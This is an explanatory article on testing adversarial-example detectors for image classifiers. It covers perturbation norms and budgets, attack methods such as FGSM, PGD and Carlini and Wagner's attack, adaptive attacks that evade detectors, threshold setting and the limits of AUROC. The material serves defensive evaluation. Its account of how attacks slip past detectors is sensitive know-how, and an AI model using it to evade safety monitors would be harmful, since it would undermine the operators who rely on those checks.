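# Measuring How Evenly an Adversarial-Example Detector Performs Across Attack Strengths and Norms

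## What a detector does, and what attack strength and norm mean

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. An adversarial-example detector scores each input and flags those that score like attacks. Most research on both concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The problem is older than modern neural networks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace it to 1988, and to spam filters in 2004.

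The usual illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added very faint noise, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Convolutional neural networks*, a review for radiologists, reprints the two pictures, which look identical to a person.

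Goodfellow and colleagues chose the noise to mislead the classifier. For each value in the image, they worked out whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's error, then moved it that way by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The altered image is x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J), where x is the original image, J is the classifier's error on the true label, ∇J is the direction in which that error grows, and ε is the size of the step. They called this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It works because many small changes add up. If a unit in the network sums n input values with weights of average size m, a worst-case step of ε on every input shifts the sum by ε × m × n. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so the shift can be large even when ε is too small to see.

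*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) divides responses to attacks into two broad kinds. One is to make the classifier robust, so that it still labels the attacked image "panda". The best-known method is adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a digit classifier's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. According to Vassilev and colleagues, it takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs.

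A developer can also leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, froze a trained classifier and attached a small network that reads its internal activations and outputs the probability of an attack. This warns the operator but doesn't recover the correct label. Metzen and colleagues suggest using the warning to switch off autonomous operation and call a human. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, give the examples of a drone that returns to base and an online service that identifies and excludes a malicious client. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) calls detection "a weaker but useful goal". But Vassilev and colleagues point to research showing that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as building a classifier that withstands them.

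### Measuring the size of an alteration

A norm is a rule for turning an alteration, which may affect thousands of pixels, into a single number. For example, an alteration might change four grey pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), by +0.03, −0.04, 0 and +0.12.

- L1 is the sum of the changes, ignoring signs: 0.03 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.12 = 0.19.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares: √(0.0009 + 0.0016 + 0 + 0.0144) = √0.0169 = 0.13.
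- L-infinity is the largest single change: 0.12.

If all four pixels change by 0.05 instead, L1 is 0.20, L2 is 0.10 and L-infinity is 0.05. This change is larger than the previous one under L1 but smaller under L2 and L-infinity, so an attack's size is defined only for a given norm.

The norm also shapes the attack. Under an L-infinity limit, changing one pixel by the full amount uses up nothing that the other pixels need, so an attack may as well change all of them. The result tends to be a faint texture across the whole picture. Under L1 every change draws on the same total, and an attack can spend most of it on a few pixels. (Older papers also use L0, which just counts the altered pixels.)

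A budget, written ε, is the largest change an attack may make, measured in a stated norm. *VoteAlign*, a 2026 detector paper, allows an L-infinity budget of 3/255, or three steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* allows 16/255, more than five times as much, and calls that a standard choice.

Budgets in different norms cannot be compared directly. Changing every value in a 32-by-32 colour image by 0.01 gives an L-infinity size of 0.01, an L2 size of about 0.55 and an L1 size of 30.72. Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, a framework for testing detectors, illustrate their method with an L1 budget of 5. With pixels running from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 5 would let the attacker replace the photograph with any other. A budget's meaning also depends on the pixel scale, which is why Carlini and Wagner (2016),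 in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, state that their distances assume a range of 0 to 1 rather than 0 to 255.

All of these norms approximate how different two images look to a person, and Carlini and Wagner concede that none does so perfectly. Real attackers may not try to keep their changes small under any of them. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages whose attackers mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, changes that can be large under every norm above.

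### Strength by budget, strength by confidence

A budget is one way to set an attack's strength. Carlini and Wagner's attack instead uses a setting called confidence, written κ (kappa). The attack has no fixed cap on the size of the alteration, and searches for the smallest one that makes the classifier wrong by a margin set by κ.

The margin applies to the classifier's logits, the raw class scores that it later converts into probabilities. Write Z(i) for the logit of class i and t for the wrong class the attacker wants. The attack minimises the size of the alteration plus a weighted penalty,

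max( highest Z(i) among the other classes − Z(t), −κ ).

Suppose the wrong class has a logit of 12 and its nearest rival has 7, so the difference, rival minus wrong class, is −5. With κ = 0, the penalty has already reached its floor, and the search can focus on shrinking the alteration. With κ = 10, the floor is −10, so the search keeps widening the gap until the wrong class leads by 10.

So a budget fixes the size of the alteration but not how wrong the classifier will be, while a confidence setting does the reverse. The two are related, as Meng and Chen (2017) observe in *MagNet*, because high-confidence attacks often need larger alterations. High-confidence attacks also tend to transfer better to models the attacker cannot inspect. Carlini and Wagner trained two digit classifiers on separate halves of a dataset and built attacks against one of them. The share of attacks that also fooled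 the other classifier rose steadily as the confidence setting κ increased from 0 to 20, where nearly all of them succeeded.

Feinman and colleagues point out that an attack working in many small steps can stop at the first wrong label or continue past it, so two attacks with the same norm and the same ε may leave the image at quite different distances beyond the classifier's boundary. A test therefore has to record the attack method along with the norm and strength, a combination called a condition.

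### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Nearly every detector gives each input a single numerical score, with higher scores being more suspicious. The detector flags an input if its score is above a cut-off called the threshold. Here are invented scores for ten images.

| Images | Scores | Flagged at threshold 0.50 | Flagged at threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.70 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
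| Successful attacks | 0.35, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of successful attacks that the detector flags. It is 80% at the lower threshold and 60% at the higher one. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of unaltered inputs that the detector flags. It is 20% at the lower threshold and 0% at the higher one. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates. For example, a threshold low enough to catch the attack that scored 0.35 would also flag two of the five unaltered images.

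A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a detector that flagged everything would catch every attack. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports a detection rate of at least 98.8% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at every budget tested, with a false-alarm rate under 55%. Few services could accept a false-alarm rate near that limit, because they would turn away about half of their honest users.

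*VoteAlign* counts only successful attacks, meaning images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. Granese and colleagues likewise discard altered images that fail to fool the classifier. This is a sensible rule for measuring harm, because a failed attack has not produced a wrong answer. But it leaves out a benefit that Xu and colleagues care about, which is that an operator who notices failed attempts may catch an attacker who is still searching for one that works.

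AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the scores without choosing a threshold. The curve plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered input, with ties counting half. The table gives 25 pairs of one attack and one unaltered image. The attack at 0.35 scores higher than three of the unaltered images, the one at 0.60 scores higher than four, and the other three score higher than all five, so the AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88. An uninformative score would have an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but a deployed detector has to run at a particular threshold, and AUROC does not measure how many attacks the detector misses there.

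### Does the attacker know about the detector?

In a fixed attack, the attacker builds an image to fool the classifier without considering the detector, and the tester runs the detector on it afterwards. Other papers call such attacks static, oblivious or non-adaptive. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the detector to evade it. Metzen and colleagues built one that maximises a weighted mix of the classifier's error and the detector's error, so that each step makes the image more likely to be misclassified, more likely to pass the detector, or both.

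The term "white-box" means that the attacker can see inside a model, but it can be confusing because it doesn't specify whether that model is the classifier, the detector or both. In *VoteAlign*, the attacker has white-box access to the classifier, including its full architecture and parameters, but the attacks aim only at misclassification and do not adapt to the detectors. Vassilev and colleagues want defenders to test against strong adaptive attacks, because past defences have looked good against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. Fixed attacks are still useful because they are easy to run and repeat, and a detector that misses them already has a problem.

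### Four families of detector

Four designs from 2017 and 2018 recur in the literature on uneven detection. They differ in what they treat as suspicious.

Feature squeezing, from Xu and colleagues, runs the classifier on the input and on a simplified copy with fewer colour levels or some smoothing. An ordinary photograph should get much the same prediction both times. If the two predictions differ by more than a threshold, the detector flags the input.

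MagNet, from Meng and Chen, uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. The autoencoder is trained only on unaltered images, so it should rebuild those well and unfamiliar inputs badly. The rebuilding error is the detection score. To catch attacks that leave this error small, a second detector compares the classifier's outputs on the input and its rebuilt version.

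*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector. In each hidden layer of the classifier, the detector measures the distances from an input to its nearest neighbours among normal examples and estimates how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. In m dimensions, doubling the distance multiplies the number of neighbours by about 2 to the power m, so the growth rate gives an estimate of dimension. Ma and colleagues found higher estimates around adversarial examples than around normal ones.

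KD-BU, from Feinman and colleagues, combines kernel density with Bayesian uncertainty. The density part measures how close the input lies, in the last hidden layer, to training images of the predicted class. The uncertainty part runs the classifier 50 times with randomly chosen units switched off and measures how much its outputs vary. A simple statistical model merges the two numbers.

Granese and colleagues divide these detectors by whether they train on attacks. LID and KD-BU learn from examples of attacks, so someone has to choose which attacks to show them. Feature squeezing and MagNet need only unaltered images. The distinction matters for testing because a detector has an unfair advantage when it is tested on the same condition it was trained on.

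### An average over whose attacks?

Testers choose which conditions to test a detector under, and habit strongly influences their choice. *VoteAlign* runs five attacks, all under one norm and at one budget. *USAD* (2026), which judges images in batches of 50, reports mainly L-infinity results because earlier studies did, and puts L2 results in an appendix. Under L2, its detection becomes nearly perfect once the budget is large enough, so its average over budgets would depend on how many small budgets the testers included.

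Xu and colleagues report that feature squeezing detected 85% of adversarial examples on ImageNet, across eleven fixed attacks, at a false-alarm rate of around 5%. If each attack contributed the same number of examples, that 85% alone could describe a detector that catches 85% of every attack, or one that catches everything from nine attacks and 17.5% from the other two. An attacker who found those two weaknesses would use only those attacks, and the deployer could not control that choice. An average over attack conditions therefore does not show how safe a detector is when the attacker chooses the condition.

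## Choosing the attacks, norms and strengths to test

A detector test begins with a table of conditions. The tester picks some norms, several budgets in each and a few attack methods, then runs every combination against the classifier. If the table leaves out the conditions in which a detector is weak, no later analysis will reveal those weaknesses. A badly built table can also produce differences between conditions that the detector did not cause.

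The test set that Granese and colleagues built for MEAD is useful to examine because it is broad and some of its choices cause problems. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The CIFAR-10 settings are below, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Norm | Attack methods | Budgets |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | PGD | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40 |
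| L2 | PGD | 0.125, 0.25, 0.3125, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 |
| L2 | Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.01 |
| L2 | HopSkipJump | 0.1 |
| L2 | DeepFool | no limit |
| L-infinity | FGSM, BIM, PGD | 0.0315, 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25, 0.3125, 0.5 |
| L-infinity | Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.3125 |
| L-infinity | Square Attack | 0.125 |
| None | Rotation and shift | rotation setting 30, shift setting 8 |

BIM, the basic iterative method, takes many small FGSM steps. PGD, projected gradient descent, does the same from a randomly nudged starting point and moves the image back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. DeepFool treats the classifier's boundary as flat, steps towards it, and repeats until the label changes. Square Attack and HopSkipJump need only the classifier's outputs. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, while HopSkipJump uses the outputs to estimate which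 direction to move in. The attack in the last row rotates and shifts the picture, which can change almost every pixel by a large amount and still leave an ordinary-looking photograph.

The table lists Carlini and Wagner's attack at an L2 budget of 0.01, but that number is almost certainly some other setting of the attack. The attack fooled the classifier on 95% of images, while PGD at 0.125 fooled it on 39%, and an attack with a twelfth of the budget could hardly do so much better. Testers can avoid this confusion by measuring the size of the changes each attack makes, in all three norms, and reporting those sizes next to the attack's settings.

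### Methods and objectives

Granese and colleagues also varied the attack's objective, which is the quantity the attack is designed to increase. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the classifier's error on the true label. They added the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Fisher-Rao distance, which both measure how far the predicted class probabilities move from those of the original image. Their fourth objective, Gini impurity, measures how uncertain the classifier's prediction is. Their version equals 1 − √(Σq²), where each q is a class probability. It is 0.29 when two classes have a probability of 50% each, and 0.01 when the split is 99% to 1%.

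An attack's objective affects where the altered image ends up relative to the classifier's decision boundary. Attacks using cross-entropy push an image far into the region of a wrong class, while those using Gini impurity leave it near the boundary, where the classifier is uncertain. Granese and colleagues illustrated this with two clouds of artificial points, a small classifier to separate them and a simple detector. A detector trained on cross-entropy attacks was 71% accurate on those attacks and 62% accurate on Gini attacks. One trained on Gini attacks was 87% accurate on those attacks and 63% accurate on cross-entropy attacks. Although this is a toy example, it is a good reason to treat the objective as part of the attack method when listing test conditions.

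Each addition multiplies the number of attacks to run. With four objectives for FGSM, BIM and PGD, the CIFAR-10 set has 134 attacks per image, 74 of them under L-infinity. A plain average over all 134 would give L-infinity attacks more than half the weight, simply because more methods exist for that norm.

A smaller table can still cover the main differences between attacks if it includes a single-step attack, a strong iterative one, one that searches for the smallest successful alteration, and one that uses no gradients. The gradient-free attack often takes the most computing time. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025), which tests a detector called TRAIT, started from 3,000 images for each attack with full access to the classifier, but from only 200 for the gradient-free Boundary attack, which still took many hours.

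Testing only one norm is risky. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to resist L-infinity attacks, then tested them on six other types, including L1 attacks, warping, and simulated fog and snow. When they raised the training budget from 4/255 to 16/255, the robustness score against L-infinity attacks rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average score against the other six fell from 42.3 to 37.5. Testing only L-infinity attacks would have missed this decline. This evidence concerns classifiers, but a detector trained on one norm could easily have the same problem. A reasonable minimum is to test L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, plus one that isn't limited by a norm, such as rotation.

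### Why equal-looking budgets differ

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, or about 0.0314, an attack may change all of them by that amount. In general, if an image has d values, an L-infinity budget of ε permits an L2 length of up to ε√d and an L1 length of up to εd. Here that gives

- L2: 0.0314 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74
- L1: 0.0314 × 3,072 ≈ 96.

The smallest L-infinity budget in the MEAD set is almost exactly 8/255. An attack within that budget can have an L1 length more than twice the largest L1 budget, 40, and an L2 length greater than every L2 budget except the largest, 2. FGSM comes close to these maximum lengths because it changes nearly every pixel value by the full step. If a detector catches more of the L-infinity attacks than the L1 attacks, the reason may be that the changes are larger, rather than that the detector is particularly sensitive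 to L-infinity attacks.

The conversion depends on picture size, so budgets don't carry over between datasets either. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common ImageNet size, 8/255 allows an L2 length of 12.2, compared with 1.74 for CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* reports results on MNIST at L2 budgets that include 1.0 and 3.0. Spread evenly over the 784 values in an MNIST picture, a budget of 1.0 moves each value by about nine steps on the 256-level scale. The same budget would move each value by between four and five steps on CIFAR-10, and by about two-thirds of a step on the 224 by 224 picture.

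### Three ways to match budgets

To separate the effect of the norm from the effect of perturbation size, a tester has to decide when an L1 budget and an L-infinity budget count as equally large.

The simplest way to match budgets is geometrically, by starting from the L-infinity budget and using the conversions above. This treats two budgets as equal if they allow the same even change across the whole image. But an L1 attack with a budget of 96 could instead turn 32 black pixels white, or change 64 pixels by half the range, wherever that would be most likely to cause a misclassification. Geometric matching therefore gives L1 attacks a large advantage.

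We can also call budgets equal if attacks at those budgets fool the classifier equally often. Granese and colleagues report how often their attacks succeeded against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. These are the rates for PGD with the cross-entropy objective.

| L1 budget | Success | L2 budget | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0.125 | 39% |
| 10 | 81% | 0.25 | 78% |
| 15 | 92% | 0.5 | 93% |
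| 20 | 95% | 1 | 94% |
| 40 | 95% | 2 | 94% |

The L1 budgets of 5 and 10 match the L2 budgets of 0.125 and 0.25 fairly well by attack success rate. Larger budgets have no unique match, because L2 budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2 all succeed about equally often and any of them could be paired with an L1 budget of 15. L-infinity is harder still to match, because FGSM, BIM and PGD together already succeeded 92% of the time at its smallest budget, so the set contains no L-infinity condition to compare with the weaker L1 and L2 ones. A tester would have to add smaller budgets, such as 1/255 and 2/255.

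Kang and colleagues avoided the ceiling by matching the strengths of attacks on classifiers that are harder to fool. For each attack and budget, they trained a series of classifiers against that attack and recorded the best accuracy any of them achieved. They then chose six budgets for each attack whose best accuracies were as close as possible to those for L-infinity budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 out of 255. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 was 71.3%. The corresponding budgets were about 1.25 for L2, with a best accuracy of 67.3%, and 6.1 for L1, with a best accuracy of 73.8%.

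So an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has at least three sets of equivalents.

| Method of matching | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 1.74 | 96 |
| Equal success against an undefended classifier | about 0.5 or more | about 15 or more |
| Equal accuracy of the best adversarially trained classifier | 1.25 | 6.1 |

The L1 column varies by a factor of almost sixteen, and some of that variation may come from the attacks themselves. Kang and colleagues replaced PGD under L1 with a different optimiser because projecting an image back into an L1 budget is awkward. A better optimiser can cause as many errors with a smaller budget. Their attacks also targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing just any error.

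The remaining option is to match by visibility. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a trial in which people tried to identify altered images. They did badly when the budget was small, succeeded more often than not from 4/255 upwards, and were right over 80% of the time at 8/255. *From Pixels to Trajectory*, however, says the change becomes perceptible at 32/255. The two results need not conflict, since people who are looking for tampering will notice more than people who are not, and the pictures differed. But visibility is an unreliable standard unless the tester runs a trial with the right kind of viewer and repeats it for each norm. Image-quality metrics such as SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure, take much less effort, but they only approximate human judgement, and a metric that works for faint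 texture may not work for a few bright dots.

The best way to match attack strengths across norms depends on the attacker. An attacker trying to get past an automated filter cares about fooling that classifier, so equal success against it is usually the best basis for comparison, provided the success rates are below their ceiling. Visibility matters when a person will look at the image. If a detector does worse on one norm under two ways of matching, the norm is more likely to be the cause.

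### How many budgets, and where to stop

Testing one budget per norm is not enough. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (*Evaluating the Evaluators*, 2025) point out that an attack may work well at one budget and poorly at others, and they prefer to plot the classifier's accuracy over a range of budgets. Kang and colleagues found a classifier that seemed to resist warping attacks when the distortions were small but had little resistance to large ones.

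Detection may not improve or worsen steadily as the attack budget grows. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tests four attacks and ten budgets, from 0.01 to 0.1, on a detector that combines two scores. As the budget grew, one score generally became better at separating attacked images from clean ones, and the other often became worse. Testing only the smallest and largest budgets would miss any dip or peak between them.

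The spacing of the budgets matters as much as their number. Kang and colleagues doubled the budget from one candidate to the next, which puts more candidates at the weak end, where a small change in budget makes a large difference to attack success. In MEAD, fifteen of the twenty budgets (five of seven for L1, four of seven for L2 and all six for L-infinity) are at the strong end, at or near the ceiling of about 95% success. Granese and colleagues note that detectors generally recognise large alterations more easily, so an average over these budgets would overstate how well most detectors perform.

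A short pilot run avoids this. The tester attacks the undefended classifier at many budgets, without running the detector, and plots the success rate. A sensible set for each norm is the budgets at which the attack fools the classifier on roughly a quarter, half, three-quarters and nearly all of the images. For CIFAR-10, the success rates above suggest L1 budgets of about 3, 5, 10 and 20, and L2 budgets of about 0.08, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.5, though another classifier would need its own pilot.

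A test becomes meaningless if the attack is too strong. With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, the largest in the MEAD set, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey rectangle, because every pixel value is within 0.5 of the middle of the range. Failing to recognise the original object in that rectangle is not a classifier error. Kang and colleagues stopped increasing the budget on ImageNet pictures once the best adversarially trained classifier fell below 25% accuracy, or once the images confused people.

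*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training* suggests a much lower limit. Based on a human trial, it argues that changes of 8/255 may already be too easy to notice to count as successful attacks, and that smaller budgets are more dangerous when a human operator is watching. That is fair for a system with an operator, but many systems, such as an upload filter that processes millions of pictures overnight, have nobody watching. For these systems, one or two conditions on the plateau are worth keeping because a detector that fails on obvious attacks has a serious fault, but testing ten of them adds very little.

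### Scoring only successful attacks

Most testers discard altered images that fail to fool the classifier, for the reasons given in the previous section. As a result, the set of images used to score the detector changes with attack strength. In the MEAD test, 45% of the images remained at an L1 budget of 5, and 95% remained at a budget of 40. The 45% were the images on which the classifier was easiest to fool.

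Suppose, for example, that 400 of 1,000 images are fragile, so a weak attack succeeds on them, and the other 600 are sturdy and need a strong one. Suppose also that the detector flags 90% of attacks on fragile images and 60% of attacks on sturdy ones, whatever the budget.

| | Successful attacks | Flagged | Detection rate | Detection rate on the 400 fragile images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak attack | 400 | 360 | 90% | 90% |
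| Strong attack | 1,000 | 720 | 72% | 90% |

The detection rate appears to drop by 18 points as attacks get stronger, although strength had no effect on the detection of any image. With other numbers, the same process could hide or exaggerate a real drop.

Granese and colleagues saw a version of this in their own results. Some detectors did better when they had to catch attacks with all four objectives than when they faced only one, although catching all four is harder on any given image. They attribute this to the two scores covering different images, since an image drops out of the single-objective test if that attack fails on it but stays in the combined test if any of the others succeeds.

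The remedy is to report a second figure for each condition, calculated only on the images that were successfully attacked in every condition compared. The last column in the example above shows this figure. The common subset consists of images that are easy to attack, so the figure doesn't measure how well the detector performs on harder ones. The subset can also be very small. With the Fisher-Rao objective and an L1 budget of 5, only 25% of images were left, and the overlap with other weak conditions could be smaller still. Comparing neighbouring budgets two at a time keeps more images. Both figures belong in the results, each with the number of images used to calculate it.

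*VoteAlign* scores all its detectors on the same attacked images, which makes the comparison between detectors fair, but the images can still differ from one attack to another. In *From Pixels to Trajectory*, between 77% and 96% of attempts succeeded depending on the attack, so 3,000 starting images would yield between about 2,300 and 2,900 to score.

### When the attack itself is faulty

A detection rate also depends on whether the attack software works properly. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and the original authors' code. They allowed each implementation 2,000 forward and backward passes in total through the classifier per image, and recorded the smallest successful alteration it found.

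They then scored each implementation against the best result that any of them had achieved. For every image they took the smallest successful alteration found by any attack, and from these they drew a curve of the classifier's accuracy as the budget grows. If A* is the area under this best curve and A is the area under the curve of the attack in question, the score is

(B − A) / (B − A*),

where B is the area that would result if accuracy never fell, up to the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. An attack that always matches the best result scores 100%, and one that finds nothing in that range scores 0%.

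The same attack could score very differently in different implementations. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9% under L1 on CIFAR-10 in its original code and about 26% in a library called ART. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the number of restarts. ART restarted the attack five times from random points, while the original ran it once, and the extra restarts used up the allowed passes before the attack could try smaller budgets. The gap might well be smaller with no cap on passes. On ImageNet under L-infinity, the original code scored lower, at 39.1% against 97% in a library called AdvLib, which by default used a different measure of the classifier's error.

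Such a fault can look like a norm effect. ART's version of APGD scored 77.5% under L-infinity on CIFAR-10, three times its L1 score. A tester who used that library for both norms would be comparing a fairly good L-infinity attack with a poor L1 attack. A poor attack that searches for the smallest successful change will find a larger one than necessary, which is usually easier to detect. With a fixed budget, a poor attack will fail on the sturdier images, so the detector will be scored only on the fragile ones. In either case, the detection rate depends as much on the attack software as on the detector.

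An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image should succeed on practically every image. The Foolbox library's version of the Brendel and Bethge attack, another gradient-based method, succeeded on only 38% of images under L1, which points to a failure in the attack rather than strength in the classifier. The MEAD attacks are also worth checking, because their success rate levels off at about 95% even when the budget is large enough to erase the picture. They may have become stuck on some images, or the total may include images that the classifier had wrong from the start. It is also easy to check that success never falls as the budget grows and that a second implementation gives similar results.

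### What recent papers test

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 use anything like the full range of the MEAD set. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) studies how to move a detector from one classifier to another. It tests three datasets, three pairs of classifiers, five amounts of training data, three random seeds and four attacks designed to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier. All 540 results for its method use an L-infinity budget of 8/255, which is also the training budget.

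| Paper | Norms and budgets | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | L-infinity, 8/255 | FGSM, PGD and variants of APGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack |
| *VoteAlign* | L-infinity, 3/255 | PGD with 40 and with 100 steps, two forms of APGD, AutoAttack |
| *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* | L-infinity, 16/255 | FGSM and PGD, illustrated on one photograph of peppers |
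| *From Pixels to Trajectory* | L-infinity, 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255 | Six with full access to the classifier, plus attacks without it |
| *A Few Large Shifts* | L-infinity, ten budgets from 0.01 to 0.1, in an appendix | FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack, Square Attack |
| *USAD* | L-infinity, 1/255 to 8/255; L0, L1 and L2 in an appendix | FGSM, BIM, PGD, AutoAttack, Carlini and Wagner's attack |

The number of attacks tested can overstate their variety. Two of the five attacks in *VoteAlign* are the same method with different numbers of steps, and AutoAttack is a bundle of attacks that includes forms of APGD. *USAD* tests the widest range.

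Papers are also hard to compare because their budgets differ. Comparing one detector's detection rate at 3/255 with another's at 16/255 gives little indication of which is better, even if both rates come from PGD on the same pictures. The closest to a common budget is L-infinity at 8/255, which *GraphRectify*, *USAD* and *From Pixels to Trajectory* all include, and the MEAD set has a nearly identical one. A new test should therefore include 8/255, whatever other budgets the pilot run suggests.

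## Setting one threshold and measuring each condition

Once the attacks are ready, the tester sets the detector's threshold using only clean images and keeps it the same for every condition. This makes the test fair, because whoever sets the threshold in a real service does not know which attack will come next.

1. Choose a false-alarm rate that the service could tolerate, such as 5% or 1%.
2. Collect clean images like those the detector will meet in use, and score them.
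3. Set the threshold so that the chosen share of these images scores above it. With 1,000 images and a rate of 5%, that means 50 images.
4. Measure the false-alarm rate again on a second set of clean images.
5. Run the detector on the successful attacks in each condition, and record how many there were and what share it flagged.

The threshold is the (1 − a) quantile of the clean scores, where a is the chosen false-alarm rate. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) uses this definition for detectors that protect chatbots, and found that thresholds set on tidy example prompts often fail on real user traffic. For an image service, the clean set should include the blurry, badly cropped and heavily compressed pictures that people upload.

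Xu and colleagues tested feature squeezing in much this way. They split their clean images in half, chose a threshold that at most 5% of one half exceeded, and checked it on the other half, where the false-alarm rate for CIFAR-10 was 4.9%. The table gives the detection rates at that threshold. Where it lists two rates, they are for two ways of choosing the wrong class that the attack aimed at. JSMA is an attack that changes a small number of influential pixels.

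| Attack | Norm | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L-infinity | 21% |
| BIM | L-infinity | 55% |
| Carlini and Wagner | L-infinity | 98%, 100% |
| DeepFool | L2 | 77% |
| Carlini and Wagner | L2 | 100%, 100% |
| Carlini and Wagner | L0 | 98%, 100% |
| JSMA | L0 | 84%, 89% |

The overall detection rate was 84.5% and the AUROC was 0.957. Neither number shows that four out of five FGSM attacks went undetected. Averaging by norm would not have helped much either, since detection rates for the L-infinity attacks alone range from 21% to 100%.

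On ImageNet, the same procedure produced a false-alarm rate of 8.3% instead of 5%, so the detection rates there are somewhat inflated. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) divides the measured false-alarm rate by the target. Here that ratio would be about 1.7, and a value near 1 means that the false-alarm rate is close to the target.

Detection rates are comparable only when the false-alarm rate is the same across conditions. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review with its own experiments, the LID detector caught 90% of rotated and shifted images with 1.8% false alarms, but 58% of HopSkipJump attacks with 10.6% false alarms. At equal false-alarm rates, the gap would be wider than 32 points, because LID did worse on HopSkipJump even with a threshold that allowed more false alarms. Feature squeezing kept a false-alarm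 rate of 5.1% throughout, so its detection rates, which ranged from 33% to 99%, are comparable.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC is the average detection rate over every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%. Nine-tenths of that range lies above 10%, where hardly any service could operate. In their paper on *pROC*, a software package for analysing ROC curves, Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) warn against judging a test by the whole area when only one end of the curve matters.

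A simple model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that clean scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Attack scores follow the same curve, shifted up by d. Irwin and Hautus (2015), in *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images*, set out the formulas for this equal-variance normal model. The threshold is z, the (1 − a) quantile of the normal distribution, which is 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5% and 2.326 for 1%. The detector flags an attack that scores above z, so

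detection rate = Φ(d − z),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. AUROC is the chance that an attack outscores a clean image, and the difference between two such scores has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, so

AUROC = Φ(d/√2).

An AUROC of 0.95 gives d = 1.645 × √2 = 2.326, since Φ(1.645) = 0.95. The detection rate is then Φ(2.326 − 1.645) = Φ(0.681), or 75%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and Φ(2.326 − 2.326) = Φ(0), or 50%, at 1%. Other values of AUROC give the following.

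| AUROC | Detection at 5% false alarms | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 32% | 13% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% |

If a stronger attack lowers AUROC from 0.99 to 0.90, the share of attacks the detector misses at a 1% false-alarm rate rises from 17% to 70%, even though an AUROC of 0.90 still looks respectable.

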